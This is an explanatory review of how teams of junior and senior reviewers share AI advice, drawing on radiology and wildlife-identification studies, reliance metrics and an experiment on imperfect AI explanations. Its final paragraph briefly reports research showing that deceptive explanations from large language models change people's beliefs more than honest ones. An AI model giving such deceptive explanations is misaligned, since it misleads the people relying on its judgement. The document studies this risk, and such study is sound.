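# Sharing one AI judgement in a team of mixed expertise: review workflows and transparency

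## How an AI judgement passes from one reviewer to the next

In many jobs, one person works out an answer with the help of an AI system and a second person checks it before anyone acts on it. For example, a resident drafts a scan report with the help of a detection tool, and an attending radiologist signs it. A human-human-AI workflow is one in which at least two people and one AI system contribute to the same decision. *The Impact of Imperfect XAI on Human-AI Decision-Making* (Morrison, Spitzer and colleagues, 2024) describes a simple case from conservation biology, as reported by the product team of WildMe.org, which makes an AI tool for recognising species and individual animals in camera-trap pictures. Organisations that use the tool had added "checks-and-balances". An entry-level biologist matches an animal with the AI's help, then asks someone more senior to review their joint decision.

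Morrison and colleagues suggest that the senior biologist could correct a junior who had followed bad advice because of a bad explanation. This is a conjecture based on informal conversations with the tool's makers, and nobody tested the workflow. In Morrison and colleagues' own experiment, 136 people identified birds, each working alone.

The errors at stake are easy to underrate. Berger-Wolf, Holmberg and colleagues (2017), in *Wildbook*, describe the software family behind the tool: it finds the animal in a photograph, compares its stripes, spots or notches with a database, and either proposes a match or declares the individual new. Biologists then use the matches to estimate populations. In the simplest method they identify n animals on one occasion and K on another, count the k animals that appear on both, and estimate the population as

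N = K × n / k

If 100 animals are recorded on each occasion and 50 of them are common to both, the estimate is 200. If the junior biologist accepts "new individual" for five animals that were already recorded on the first occasion, the number in common, k, falls to 45 and the estimate rises to 222. The 22 extra animals aren't real, and the senior colleague's review is the last chance to remove them.

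How good that chance is depends on what she receives. Morrison and colleagues say only that she receives the joint decision of the junior and the AI. She might see the entry alone, the entry with the AI's candidate photographs, or both with a note of the junior's doubts.

### Terms

The first reviewer judges a case and the second reviewer checks it. Radiologists call these reviewers readers, and an AI can take either role. AI advice is the AI's proposed answer, such as "this is zebra 214" or "this scan shows a haemorrhage". An explanation is whatever the system shows to support that answer. Morrison and colleagues used a sentence listing visible features, such as a yellow belly and a grey head, and a set of three similar photographs. An explanation may not fit the advice. For example, a system may name the right species but cite a marking that the species lacks. An explanation that may fail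 to fit its advice in this way is called imperfect, whether or not the advice is right.

A confidence score is a number or label that shows how likely the advice is to be correct. A transparency mechanism is anything that shows people how an AI judgement arose or how far to trust it. Transparency mechanisms include explanations, confidence scores, labels that mark machine-generated text, and logs of who changed what. The labels and logs record provenance, meaning which parts of a judgement came from the AI, which came from a person, and in what order. A tailored explanation has content, detail or tone that fits the expertise of the person who sees it.

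People can go wrong with AI advice by following it when it is wrong (over-reliance) or by rejecting it when it is right (under-reliance). To measure this, Morrison and colleagues had each participant answer once before seeing the advice and once after. They then calculated two shares, which they took from earlier work by Schemmer and colleagues:

- RAIR (relative AI reliance): of the cases where the person was at first wrong and the AI right, the share in which the person switched to the right answer.
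- RSR (relative self-reliance): of the cases where the person was at first right and the AI wrong, the share in which the person kept the right answer.

Suppose a biologist is at first wrong about 20 animals that the AI gets right, and she switches to the AI's answer on 15 of them. Her RAIR is 15/20, or 0.75. She is also right at first about 10 animals that the AI gets wrong, and she keeps her answer on four of them, so her RSR is 0.4. Switching to the AI's answer corrected 15 of her answers and made six wrong. If her final accuracy is higher than both her unaided accuracy and the AI's, the pair has reached complementary performance.

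Anchoring is the influence of an answer someone has already seen on her later judgement, even when she believes she is judging afresh. It differs from over-reliance in that the anchor may be correct, in which case it does no harm on that occasion, and may come from a colleague as easily as from a machine.

### Five arrangements

The wildlife workflow is an instance of *validation*, in which a junior works with the AI and a senior approves or changes the result. The senior sees the case and the junior's conclusion and, depending on the software, may also see the AI's advice and its explanation. The AI has already influenced the junior's conclusion, but the senior cannot tell how much unless the system records the conclusion's provenance.

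In *AI-first reading*, the AI analyses the case first, and the human reviewer then receives the case and the AI's advice but no colleague's opinion. Goldsmith-Pinkham (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed nearly 400 radiologists and more than 100,000 scans in a hospital system that was introducing an AI for pulmonary embolism, a blockage in the arteries of the lung. On average, the radiologists agreed with the AI 84% of the time when it flagged an embolism and 97% of the time when it flagged none. But some radiologists rejected half of the positive flags and others accepted nearly all of them, so the amount of checking a flag received depended heavily on who read the scan.

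"AI first" can also mean something milder. Pranav Rajpurkar and Eric Topol have argued for giving radiologists and AI separate roles, in a proposal summarised in *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans*, from the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA). In their AI-first model, the software might only assemble the clinical background from the patient's records before the radiologist interprets the images. The radiologist would then receive a summary of the history rather than a verdict, although a summary can leave things out. In their doctor-first model, the radiologist starts the diagnosis, and the AI then drafts the report and suggests follow-up.

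*Separate reading with arbitration* comes from breast screening. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* describes double reading, which many programmes use, including Germany's. Two radiologists interpret each mammogram independently, and a consensus conference or an arbitrator may settle the result. The second reader receives only the case. The two readings may still not be statistically independent, since both readers may misread the same difficult images.

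An AI can enter this scheme at several points. *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* (2026), a review article, describes a simulation by Ng and colleagues on more than 280,000 mammography examinations. The AI counts as the second reader when it agrees with the first radiologist, and every disagreement goes to a second radiologist. This design cut second human readings by up to 87%. Because the second radiologist receives only disputed cases, she knows that the AI and a colleague disagreed, even if her screen shows only the images.

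ScreenTrustCAD, a prospective screening study, kept both radiologists and added the AI as a third reader. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, the radiologists read without seeing the AI's results, and any examination the AI scored above a set risk threshold went to the consensus conference, even if neither radiologist had flagged it.

That conference is an example of a fourth arrangement, the *group decision*, in which several people consider the advice together. They all see the case, the earlier conclusions and the AI's flag at about the same time, so none of them is a second reviewer in the ordinary sense. Each also hears whatever a colleague says first.

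An AI's score can also determine how many people review a case, which is called *triage*. In the Swedish MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women either to standard double reading or to a procedure in which an AI scored each examination from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) gives the latest result, which was 1.55 interval cancers (cancers missed at screening and found before the next round or within two years) per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without. Chance could explain that difference, but the result met the trial's criterion for AI-supported screening being no worse. Screening with AI caught 80.5% of cancers, against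 73.8% without, and both procedures correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women (their specificity). *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports 44.2% fewer screen readings with AI support.

Lång, Josefsson and colleagues report in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* that the second reader in the MASAI trial could see the first reader's assessment and the AI's risk score. Readers looked at each examination first without the AI's marks on suspicious areas, then with any marks the system provided. Because the trial compared one whole procedure with another, it cannot show whether seeing the first reader's assessment helped or hurt.

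The MASAI score is also easy to misread without instruction. The makers calibrated the scale so that roughly a tenth of examinations fall on each step, so a 10 places a woman in the riskiest tenth but does not mean she is likely to have cancer. In the trial's first safety analysis, radiologists found 244 cancers among about 40,000 women in the AI group. Even if all 244 cancers had been in women who scored 10, only about 6% of the women with that score would have been found to have cancer.

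Triage can also determine who reviews a scan. *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* summarises a field study in which Zając and colleagues interviewed radiologists in Denmark and Kenya. Interviewees imagined systems that would send positive findings to seniors and give juniors the apparently normal scans to verify. This would save seniors time, but it would leave the least experienced people to catch whatever the AI had missed.

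### One team, two kinds of access

A single department can use more than one of these arrangements in a day. *Real-Life Performance of a Commercially Available AI Tool for Post-Traumatic Intracranial Hemorrhage* (Mabit, Lepoittevin and colleagues, 2025) covers 682 head scans from the emergency radiology unit in Poitiers, France. One of 17 residents wrote a preliminary report on each scan, and one of 28 senior radiologists validated it. The AI supplied a short PDF report, which read "no findings" if it detected nothing. If it detected something, it also supplied a copy of the images with the suspect areas marked.

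From 8:30 a.m. until midnight, the resident and the senior both had the AI result at once. After midnight, the resident reported without it, and the senior who validated the report the next morning had the images, the resident's unaided conclusion and the AI result. That senior therefore had two opinions that had not influenced each other, whereas during the day the resident might already have adopted the AI's answer before the senior received the report.

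On the 164 night scans, residents found 18 of the 21 haemorrhages and the AI found 19, including two of the three that the residents had missed. Mabit and colleagues report that the two together found 20 of the 21, a sensitivity of 95.2%, with an overall accuracy of 98.8%. They suggest that hospitals might use such a pairing to postpone the senior's review.

The combined figure is not strong enough evidence for that claim. Mabit and colleagues calculated it afterwards by combining the residents' results with the AI's; no resident worked with the AI on those scans. Converting their percentages back into counts gives six false alarms for the AI on the night scans and one for the residents, yet the combined figure includes only one. The calculation therefore counts the AI's two extra finds but none of its extra false alarms, which assumes that someone told them apart without error. In the actual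 workflow, the senior radiologist had to tell them apart, and the figure is supposed to make that review less urgent.

Three final reports were wrong, all from the day shift. One missed a haemorrhage and two described one that was not there. Each time the AI had been right, and the resident and the senior signed off a wrong answer with the correct one available to them. This looks like under-reliance by the whole team, but the final reports cannot show whether the resident rejected the AI's advice, the senior did, or neither opened it. Three errors in 518 daytime scans and none in 164 at night are far too few to favour either arrangement. The experts who determined the true answers could also see the existing reports and may have anchored on them.

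### Expertise, knowledge of AI, and rank

The labels "junior" and "senior" combine three things that a workflow designer should keep separate. One is expertise in the subject, such as the ability to recognise a haemorrhage or a warbler. Morrison and colleagues measured this with an identification test on six birds, because people may misjudge their own skill. They did not ask participants what they knew about AI, which they list as a limitation of their study.

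Knowledge of AI includes knowing where a particular tool tends to fail. In Poitiers, 16 of the AI's 46 false alarms came from calcium deposits and nine from an imaging artefact. A resident who has seen a dozen such alarms may know much less about haemorrhages than a senior who rarely opens the tool, but still judge the next alarm better. This knowledge can also change quickly. Goldsmith-Pinkham found that radiologists at first rejected 30% of the AI's positive flags and by the second year only 12%. Their knowledge of lung anatomy presumably hadn't changed that much. They may have learned when to trust the tool or stopped challenging its flags, and the rejection rate alone can't distinguish the two.

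Rank determines who makes the final decision. Higher-ranking reviewers usually know more about the subject, but not necessarily more about AI, and they may read before or after the others. In MASAI, for example, the second reader was simply another breast radiologist.

Most experiments on AI advice avoid these complications because they have one person and one AI. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), which studies advice from several AIs at once, notes that research on human-AI decisions has mostly studied a single AI advisor, and its own design still has only one human decision-maker. With one person, a researcher can record an answer before and after the advice arrives and use the two to calculate RAIR and RSR. A second reviewer often has no chance to answer before the advice can influence her, because her first sight of the case may already include a colleague's conclusion that draws on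 it. An explanation that helped the colleague decide whether to follow the AI may be little help to her in deciding whether to follow the colleague. The one-person studies don't show what each reviewer needs to see, or when.

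## How experience changes the use people make of AI advice

Studies of one person using one AI can at least show whether residents and consultants treat the same advice differently. People often claim that juniors gain the most from AI. If this is true, a department might give residents the fullest explanations and consultants a flag with no explanation. But a gain in accuracy doesn't show how someone used the advice, so testing the claim requires measuring use separately.

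*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines appropriate reliance as the ability to tell correct AI advice from incorrect advice and to act on the difference. RAIR and RSR put numbers on that ability. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) gives the formulas, which come from Schemmer and colleagues:

RAIR = CAIR / CA

RSR = CSR / IA

The denominators are CA, the number of cases where the person was at first wrong and the AI right, and IA, the number where the person was at first right and the AI wrong. The numerators, CAIR (correct AI reliance) and CSR (correct self-reliance), count the cases in each group that the person ended up getting right. Ideally, both shares equal 1 (*Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, 2025).

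Suppose a junior biologist decides whether the animal in each of 100 photographs is new or already in the database. Her first answer is wrong in 40 cases where the AI is right, and she switches to the AI's answer in 30 of them, so her RAIR is 30/40, or 0.75. Her first answer is right in 10 cases where the AI is wrong, and she keeps it in four, so her RSR is 0.40. Assume that she and the AI are both right about 40 of the other photographs and both wrong about 10, and that she never changes an answer the AI shares. She starts with 50 right answers, gains 30 and loses six, which leaves her with 74, compared with 80 for the AI alone.

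The same sum works for anyone who changes her mind only when the AI disagrees:

change in right answers = RAIR × CA − (1 − RSR) × IA

### What accuracy hides

Two hypothetical colleagues, Ana and Ben, begin with the same 100 answers as the junior. Ana adopts every answer the AI gives. Her RAIR is 1, her RSR is 0, and she finishes with 80 right. Ben switches to the AI's answer in only 30 of the 40 cases where he should, but he never gives up a right answer. His RAIR is 0.75, his RSR is 1, and he also finishes with 80 right.

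Accuracy alone doesn't distinguish Ana from Ben. But suppose the next 100 photographs come from cameras that the AI handles badly. There are again 50 disagreements and 40 photographs that everyone gets right, but now the AI is right in 20 of the disagreements and the biologist in 30. If Ana and Ben carry on as before, Ana scores 60 and Ben scores 85.

Counting how often people follow the AI doesn't solve the problem. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) includes a measure called the switch fraction, the share of initial disagreements in which the person moved to the AI's answer. On the first batch, Ana's switch fraction is 1 and Ben's is 0.6. A manager who wanted staff to make full use of an expensive tool might well prefer Ana's score.

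RAIR and RSR leave out every case where the person and the AI agreed from the start, because agreement doesn't show whether the person relied on the AI. The 10 photographs that both got wrong therefore count in neither share. A second reviewer still has good reason to worry about them, because they reach her with two matching opinions. RSR is also hard to estimate when the AI is good, because there are few wrong answers to resist. Four cases out of 10 give an RSR of 0.40, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.17 to 0.69.

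Two people can also use advice equally well and gain very different amounts from it. Suppose the junior and a senior both have an RAIR and an RSR of 0.8. The junior has 40 errors that the AI could correct and 10 right answers that it could spoil, so she gains 32 and loses two, a net improvement of 30 points. The senior starts with 80 right answers and has only 10 errors that the AI could correct. It could also spoil 10 of her right answers, so she gains eight and loses two, a net improvement of six points.

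### Do juniors gain most?

In *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography by Radiologists* (Goh, Du and colleagues, 2025), 17 radiologists in Singapore read mammograms from 500 women, half of whom had cancer. Each radiologist read all the mammograms without AI, then read them again a month later with an AI that highlighted suspicious regions and gave those regions risk scores. Sensitivity here means the share of cancers that the radiologists found.

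| Readers | Sensitivity alone | Sensitivity with AI | Accuracy alone | Accuracy with AI | Time saved per mammogram |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 junior residents | 56.9% | 61.6% | 75.8% | 78.9% | 19.7 s |
| 4 senior residents | 55.4% | 64.1% | 76.1% | 80.4% | 8.1 s |
| 4 consultants | 68.5% | 70.5% | 82.3% | 83.9% | 10.4 s |

Both groups of residents found significantly more cancers with the AI, while chance could explain the consultants' two-point gain. This fits the claim only loosely. The senior residents gained the most, although they were in their final year, and they had started out no better than the juniors. The 95% confidence interval for the consultants' gain runs from −1.9 to 6.4 points, which includes the juniors' 4.7, so the consultants may have gained as much as the juniors. Everyone also read without the AI first and with it second, and practice may have helped the residents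 more than the consultants. Even with the AI, both groups of residents found fewer cancers than the consultants did without it.

Goh and colleagues also counted the readings in which the radiologist's final answer differed from the AI's. Together with the accuracies in the table, those counts imply that the AI was right about roughly 426 of the 500 women, or 85%. No group matched that accuracy, even with the AI's help. Where the AI was right, junior residents still gave a wrong answer in about 15% of readings and consultants in about 10%. Where it was wrong, the juniors got the right answer 42% of the time and the consultants 49%. The consultants did better on both measures, but these figures are not RAIR and RSR because they cover only final answers. A consultant who was right where the AI was wrong may have resisted bad advice or may have found the case easy.

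Pooling more studies hasn't settled whether less experienced readers benefit more from AI. Singh, Gunda and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on Radiologist Performance*, combined studies of lung-nodule detection on CT scans. With AI, the share of nodules found rose by 17.4 percentage points for less experienced readers and 11 points for senior readers. Singh and colleagues warn against taking this difference as evidence that juniors benefit more. The first figure comes from three studies and the second from one, and the definition of junior varies between studies. One classed a reader with five years' experience as less experienced, while another classed five years as senior. The studies are also dated, ranging from 2010 to 2022, and some tested detection software that predates deep learning.

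Two other meta-analyses don't support the claim either. *Deep Learning Algorithms Versus Radiologists in Digital Breast Tomosynthesis*, which covers a form of three-dimensional mammography, found no significant improvement with AI for juniors or seniors. *Diagnostic accuracy of AI-assisted versus independent physician interpretation for bone fractures* found that juniors with AI performed worse than seniors with AI, after adjusting for the type of scan. That result compares how well each group performed with AI, so juniors may still have improved more than seniors and remained behind.

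### Why the gap can persist

A tool's function may matter as much as who uses it. In *Evaluation of the performance of radiologists assisted by AI*, Yoon, Kang and colleagues (2026) gave three senior and three junior radiologists CT scans from 277 patients with colorectal cancer. The software outlined and measured spots in the liver, but the radiologists had to decide whether each spot was a metastasis or something harmless, such as a cyst.

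The juniors were weaker than the seniors at telling metastases from harmless spots, but not at finding spots. When Yoon and colleagues asked for every spot, the juniors working alone found 65% and the seniors 58%. With the AI, the juniors' rate fell to 62% and the seniors' rose to 60%. When the task was to report only suspected metastases, the seniors correctly dismissed 95.8% of harmless spots without AI and the juniors 83.8%. With AI, the figures were 94.7% and 84.5%. Outlining a spot does little to help a reader who has already seen it but misjudges it.

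The AI also affected the two groups' speed differently. On suspected metastases, the juniors' median reading time fell from 38 seconds to 29, while the seniors' rose from 10 to 12. Yoon and colleagues suggest that comparing the original images with the marked ones may add more time than it saves for a fast reader. The study had only six readers, the juniors and seniors did the sessions in different orders, and the software's maker funded it.

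Di Noto, Jankowski and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing workflow impact and clinical utility of AI-assisted brain aneurysm detection*, tested only two radiologists, one with two years' experience in neuroimaging and one with 13. Of 47 aneurysms, the junior missed 10 alone and eight with the AI, and the senior missed six either way. The AI missed 12, so it was less sensitive than either reader, and it averaged 1.62 false alarms per scan. Both readers took about 15 seconds longer with the AI. Among 63 people without an aneurysm, the junior raised false alarms for 18 alone and 20 with the AI, and the senior raised them for none alone and one with the AI. One reader at each level can't show what juniors or seniors do in general, but in this case a tool less sensitive than either reader helped even the junior very little.

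### Same behaviour, different gains

The most striking support for this claim comes from an older experiment, *Rams, Hounds and White Boxes* (2023). Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues asked 44 heart doctors (25 residents and 19 specialists) to diagnose 20 electrocardiograms (ECGs) with advice from a simulated AI that was right 70% of the time. One group recorded a diagnosis before seeing the advice. In that group, accuracy rose from 45% to 63% among the less experienced doctors after they saw the advice, and from 66% to 68% among the experts.

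Cabitza and colleagues suggest that doctors with less expertise trusted the AI more, but equally uncritical use of the advice could have produced the gains in both groups. This can be shown by assuming that the doctors changed their minds only when the AI disagreed with them, and that their errors were unrelated to the AI's. The second assumption is surely too simple, since hard ECGs are hard for everyone, but it allows a rough estimate of how often each kind of disagreement occurred. The novices would have been wrong while the AI was right in 38.5% of cases, and right while it was wrong in 13.5%. For the experts, the figures would be 23.8% and 19.8%. If both groups had an RAIR of 0.75 and an RSR of 0.20, the formula gives a gain of about 18 points for the novices and two for the experts, which matches the observed gains.

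The order of the steps made a larger difference than experience. A second group of doctors saw the AI's diagnosis together with the ECG, before answering. Novices in this group scored 83% and experts 82%, both well above the AI's own 70%. The novices scored 20 points higher than those in the first group did after seeing the advice, and the experts 14 points higher. After seeing the advice, novices and experts differed by five points in the first group and one in the second. The comparison between the groups rests on only 20 ECGs, and nobody can calculate the second group's RAIR or RSR because its doctors gave no unaided answer.

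### When the advice is badly wrong

RSR counts subtle and absurd AI errors alike. *Upskilling or deskilling* (Savardi, Signoroni and colleagues, 2025) examined how the size of an error affects trainees. At a hospital in Brescia, Italy, four first-year and four third-year residents scored lung damage from COVID-19 on chest X-rays, using a scale from 0 to 18. Each resident scored 50 images alone, 50 with AI advice available at the click of a button, and 50 with the advice always on screen. Expert radiologists had agreed that an error of up to two points was acceptable.

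On average, residents made smaller errors with the AI and agreed with each other more. When the AI was off by two to three points, their errors grew almost point for point with its errors, but beyond three points they stopped growing. The third-years' line was nearly flat and the first-years' sloped slightly downward, so two more years of training brought no obvious advantage, although four residents per training year is a very small sample.

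Savardi and colleagues describe the residents as resilient to the AI's larger errors. That seems generous, because in those cases the residents were still off by an average of 2.88 points when they could call up the AI and 2.75 when it was always on screen, both outside the acceptable limit. The AI may not have misled them, since an image that is hard for the software to score may also be hard for a resident who never sees the AI's score. The safest reading is that even first-year residents stop following a score that is far enough off. Moderate errors are more worrying for a team, because the resident may pass them on and the senior may have no reason to look more closely.

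### What years of experience predict

The most direct test of whether experience predicts benefit also predates 2025. In *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024) analysed data from 140 radiologists who read chest X-rays with and without AI. For each of 15 findings, such as a collapsed lung, the radiologist gave a probability from 0 to 100, and Yu and colleagues measured how far it was from the true value. Averaged over all findings, the AI's effect ranged from 1.3 points worse for one radiologist to 1.4 points better for another.

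Yu and colleagues then tried to predict which radiologists would benefit more, using years of experience, specialisation in chest imaging and previous use of AI tools. The group predicted to benefit more improved by 0.07 points and the other group by 0.09, so the prediction did not identify who would benefit more. Both figures are uncertain enough that a moderate difference is possible, but there is no sign of the large one that the common claim implies.

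Skill without AI was also a poor predictor of who benefited from it, and Yu and colleagues pointed out that reversion to the mean can make it look like a better one. Suppose two equally good radiologists read the same X-rays twice, first alone and then with an AI that does nothing. If one is unlucky on the first reading and the other is lucky, the unlucky one will probably do better the second time and the lucky one worse, so the AI will seem to have helped the weaker reader. Weaker readers did appear to gain significantly more when Yu and colleagues measured skill and benefit on the same X-rays, but the relationship was no longer significant when they used separate X-rays.

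This problem affects studies that sort people by their unaided scores. In *Effect of spatial resolution on the diagnostic performance of machine-learning radiomics model*, a radiologist with 26 years' experience improved significantly with AI, while a colleague with 15 years' experience and a higher unaided score did not. One suggested explanation is a ceiling effect, meaning that the stronger reader had less room to improve, but with only two readers, chance would explain the difference equally well. The Singapore study is less vulnerable to this problem because Goh and colleagues grouped readers by training rather than by score.

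Although weaker readers have more errors to correct, they didn't gain reliably more in the chest X-ray data. Some of them may also have been worse at judging the AI's advice, which would cancel part of that advantage. Yu and colleagues did find that readers benefited less from the AI where its predictions were less accurate.

Years of experience partly predict how many mistakes a person makes alone, and so how many the AI could correct, but the final-year residents in Singapore showed that even this link is weak. Experience is a much poorer guide to whether someone will accept a good flag or resist a bad one. The radiologists in Goldsmith-Pinkham's study differed widely in how many positive flags they rejected, and two residents in the same year of training could differ just as much.

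A resident who accepts all the AI's advice would need different things from the system than one who rejects good flags. The first might benefit from recording her own answer before the advice appears, or from a list of the tool's typical mistakes. The second might need to see how often such flags have proved right. A display set by job title would treat them identically, even if it fitted explanations to expertise. This is an inference from people who worked alone with an AI and saw the original case. A senior who receives the AI's answer inside a colleague's report may behave differently.

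A department could measure its own staff by recording their answers before and after the advice, but this would be slow. If the AI is wrong in 15% of cases and a reader is at first right in half of those, collecting 100 cases for her RSR takes more than 1,300 readings. A test set with many known AI errors would be quicker, though staff who notice how often the tool fails in the test may trust it less there than they do at work.

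## When the explanation is wrong

A junior's report can include the AI's reasons as well as its answer, and the reasons may be wrong even when the answer is right. RAIR and RSR don't capture this, because they sort cases only by whether the advice was right. Morrison and colleagues therefore also asked whether each explanation fitted the advice it came with.

An explanation "fits" if it is true of the species the AI names, even if the photograph shows a different bird. Morrison and colleagues checked the AI's sentences against a field guide from the Cornell Lab of Ornithology and classed a sentence as unfitting if any part of it was false of the named species. The AI's advice can also be right or wrong, so there are four combinations. Morrison, Spitzer and colleagues' shorter account of the study, *Imperfect Natural Language Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making*, illustrates three of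 them, and the magnolia warbler example comes from the original paper.

| Advice | Explanation | Species the AI named | Features it cited | What was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Fitting | Magnolia warbler | Yellow belly, black stripes on the breast, grey head | Nothing |
| Right | Unfitting | Cerulean warbler | White belly, grey head | Cerulean warblers don't have a grey head |
| Wrong | Fitting | American goldfinch | Yellow, with black and white wings and a small beak | True of goldfinches, but the bird was another species |
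| Wrong | Unfitting | Yellow-billed cuckoo | White, with a black wing and a large black beak | The bird was another species, and the cuckoo is brown with a white belly |

The goldfinch error is hard to catch because the explanation agrees with the field guide. A reviewer will notice it only if she compares the explanation with the bird itself.

The system could also explain its answer with three photographs, the training images it picked as most similar to the bird. These fitted if all three showed the species the AI had named, and didn't fit if at least two showed other species. For example, the AI correctly named a Nashville warbler but showed photographs of a painted bunting, a yellow-breasted chat and an American redstart. The photographs had no species labels, so people had to judge the match by eye.

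### The bird experiment

Morrison and colleagues recruited 136 people through birding and conservation groups and through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. They used scores on the six-bird test to divide the participants into 83 experts, who averaged 84%, and 53 non-experts, who averaged 39%. Each person then identified each of twelve birds twice, before and after seeing the AI's advice, and had to open the explanation before moving on. The researchers randomly assigned each person to see explanations as either sentences or photographs throughout.

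By design, the AI was right about six of the twelve birds. Each of the four combinations came up three times, once each in an assertive ("definitely"), a tentative ("might be") and a neutral tone.

The accuracies below come from the final scores and the gains that Morrison and colleagues report.

| Group | Explanation | Accuracy alone | Accuracy with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41 experts | Sentences | 48.2% | 56.9% |
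| 42 experts | Photographs | 45.8% | 55.4% |
| 28 non-experts | Sentences | 6.3% | 45.8% |
| 25 non-experts | Photographs | 8.3% | 43.0% |

The experts reached complementary performance, meaning they did better with the AI than either they or the AI did alone. The non-experts improved far more but stayed below the AI's 50% accuracy, which they could have matched by copying every answer. The experts could also have done much better. If their initial accuracy was the same on the birds the AI got right and the birds it got wrong, perfect use of the advice would have raised it to about 73%.

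When the explanation didn't fit, the non-experts' accuracy fell from 48.8% to 42.9% with sentences and from 49.3% to 36.7% with photographs. The experts reached complementary performance whether or not the explanation fitted.

Tone made no detectable difference to anyone's RAIR or RSR, which counts against proposals to adjust tone to expertise. When Morrison and colleagues asked people about tone, 31 of the 136 wanted it to follow the AI's confidence in each answer, and 10 wanted it to match their own confidence or knowledge. The experiment couldn't test whether following the AI's confidence would help, because "definitely" came with wrong answers as often as with right ones. People might respond to a tone that followed the AI's real confidence, because it would give them some information.

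### Deception of Reliance

To measure how much an explanation's fit changes people's use of advice, Morrison and colleagues introduced Deception of Reliance, or DoR. It is a simple difference, and there is one for each kind of reliance:

DoR(RAIR) = RAIR with fitting explanations − RAIR with unfitting explanations

DoR(RSR) = RSR with fitting explanations − RSR with unfitting explanations

A positive DoR means people used the advice better when the explanation fitted. For non-experts with photographs, DoR(RAIR) was 0.26, meaning that when they were at first wrong and the AI was right, they were 26 percentage points less likely to reach the right answer if the photographs didn't fit.

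The 26-point drop accounts for nearly all of the non-experts' lost accuracy. If we convert the percentages back into counts, the 25 non-experts gave 74 right answers with fitting photographs and 55 with unfitting ones, a loss of 19. They saw 75 birds with right advice and unfitting photographs, and a drop of 26 points on nearly all of those would mean about 19 fewer right answers. So the unfitting photographs lowered accuracy mainly by making non-experts less likely to follow right advice. Non-experts could not have lost many right answers by following wrong advice, because at most 25 of their 300 first answers were right. That small number also makes their RSR too uncertain to say much about.

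The results for sentences are harder to interpret. The non-experts' DoR(RAIR) was only 0.03, which chance could easily explain. A value that small would account for two or three of the ten answers they lost, so something else, possibly luck, must have contributed.

Morrison and colleagues also combine the two differences into one number:

DoR = √(DoR(RAIR)² + DoR(RSR)²)

This gives 0.32 for experts and 0.26 for non-experts with photographs, and 0.11 and 0.06 with sentences. The number is of limited use to a workflow designer. Squaring removes the minus signs, so it measures how strongly people responded to an explanation's fit but not whether the response helped them. For experts with photographs, it combines a DoR(RAIR) of 0.16, where pictures that didn't fit did harm, with a DoR(RSR) of −0.28, where they helped.

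### Tidy pictures and wrong answers

The −0.28 is the most surprising result in the study. When experts were right at first and the AI was wrong, they kept their answer 57% of the time if the photographs didn't fit the AI's advice, but only 29% of the time if they did. Explanations that were correct by the study's definition therefore misled experts more often. Each percentage is based on roughly 58 answers, assuming that the experts were right at first as often on these birds as on the others, but a gap this large is unlikely to be due to chance.

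Morrison and colleagues suggest that consistency is responsible, because people take three similar pictures as a sign of certainty but have doubts when the pictures are mixed. In support of this, one participant commented that assertive wording was appropriate when all the reference pictures matched.

But consistency can't be the whole explanation. When the advice was wrong and the photographs didn't match it, they showed a mixture of species in only 40% of cases. In the other 60%, all three showed the same species, which was not the one the AI had named and was sometimes the correct one. For example, the AI once mistook a Tennessee warbler for an orange-crowned warbler and then displayed three photographs of Tennessee warblers. An expert whose first answer was "Tennessee warbler" would understandably have kept it after seeing those photographs. Some of the 57% may therefore reflect good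 evidence that the system supplied by accident.

It would also be unfair to call the experts careless. In the experiment, an explanation's fit gave no clue to whether the advice was right, because Morrison and colleagues paired fitting and unfitting explanations equally often with right and wrong answers. In everyday use, it probably would. If the pictures most similar to a bird all belong to the species the AI has named, the AI is more likely to be right than if they belong to three different species. An expert who relies on this clue will usually do well, but she will be misled when the AI confuses two species that look alike, which is when a team most needs her.

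The experts showed no such pattern with sentences. Their DoR(RSR) was 0.09, which chance could explain. The sentences were short and often general enough to fit several species, so even a fitting sentence may not have been very persuasive. Morrison and colleagues warn against ranking the two kinds of explanation, since a sentence and three photographs convey different information and go wrong in different ways.

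### Who is most affected

*Imperfections of XAI* (Spitzer, Morrison and colleagues, 2025) looked for differences in cognitive style, meaning whether people prefer to take in information as words or pictures. Participants had rated themselves on a questionnaire. The paper reports the same 136 people, group sizes and accuracies as the original experiment, so it is a further analysis of that experiment, not a replication.

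People with a verbal style lost the most accuracy when the sentences didn't fit. Their accuracy with the AI fell from 63.5% with fitting sentences to 51.0% without them, while that of people with a visual style fell from 50.0% to 44.0%. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that people who think in words rely more on a written explanation, so a wrong one harms them more. If they are right, giving people the kind of explanation they prefer would help them when it is correct but also make them more vulnerable to its errors.

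This is too weak a basis for a workplace policy of sorting staff into verbal and visual reviewers. Judging from the percentages, the verbal group had 16 birdwatchers, or 32 at most. The questionnaire is also of doubtful value, since Spitzer and colleagues acknowledge that psychologists dispute whether cognitive styles are a sound idea.

### How far the experiment reaches

The system's sentences came from a model that Hendricks and colleagues published in 2021. It was trained on descriptions by crowd workers, not ornithologists, and could produce "a white bird with a black wing" but not a paragraph on moult or wing bars. Newer language models write much more fluently, which is a reason for concern. Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025), in *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, found that deceptive explanations changed people's beliefs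 about misinformation more often than honest ones did. Deliberate deception differs from honest error, but both can produce a well-written paragraph supporting something false. The weak effect of sentences in the bird experiment may therefore be a poor guide to the effect of a modern system's explanations.

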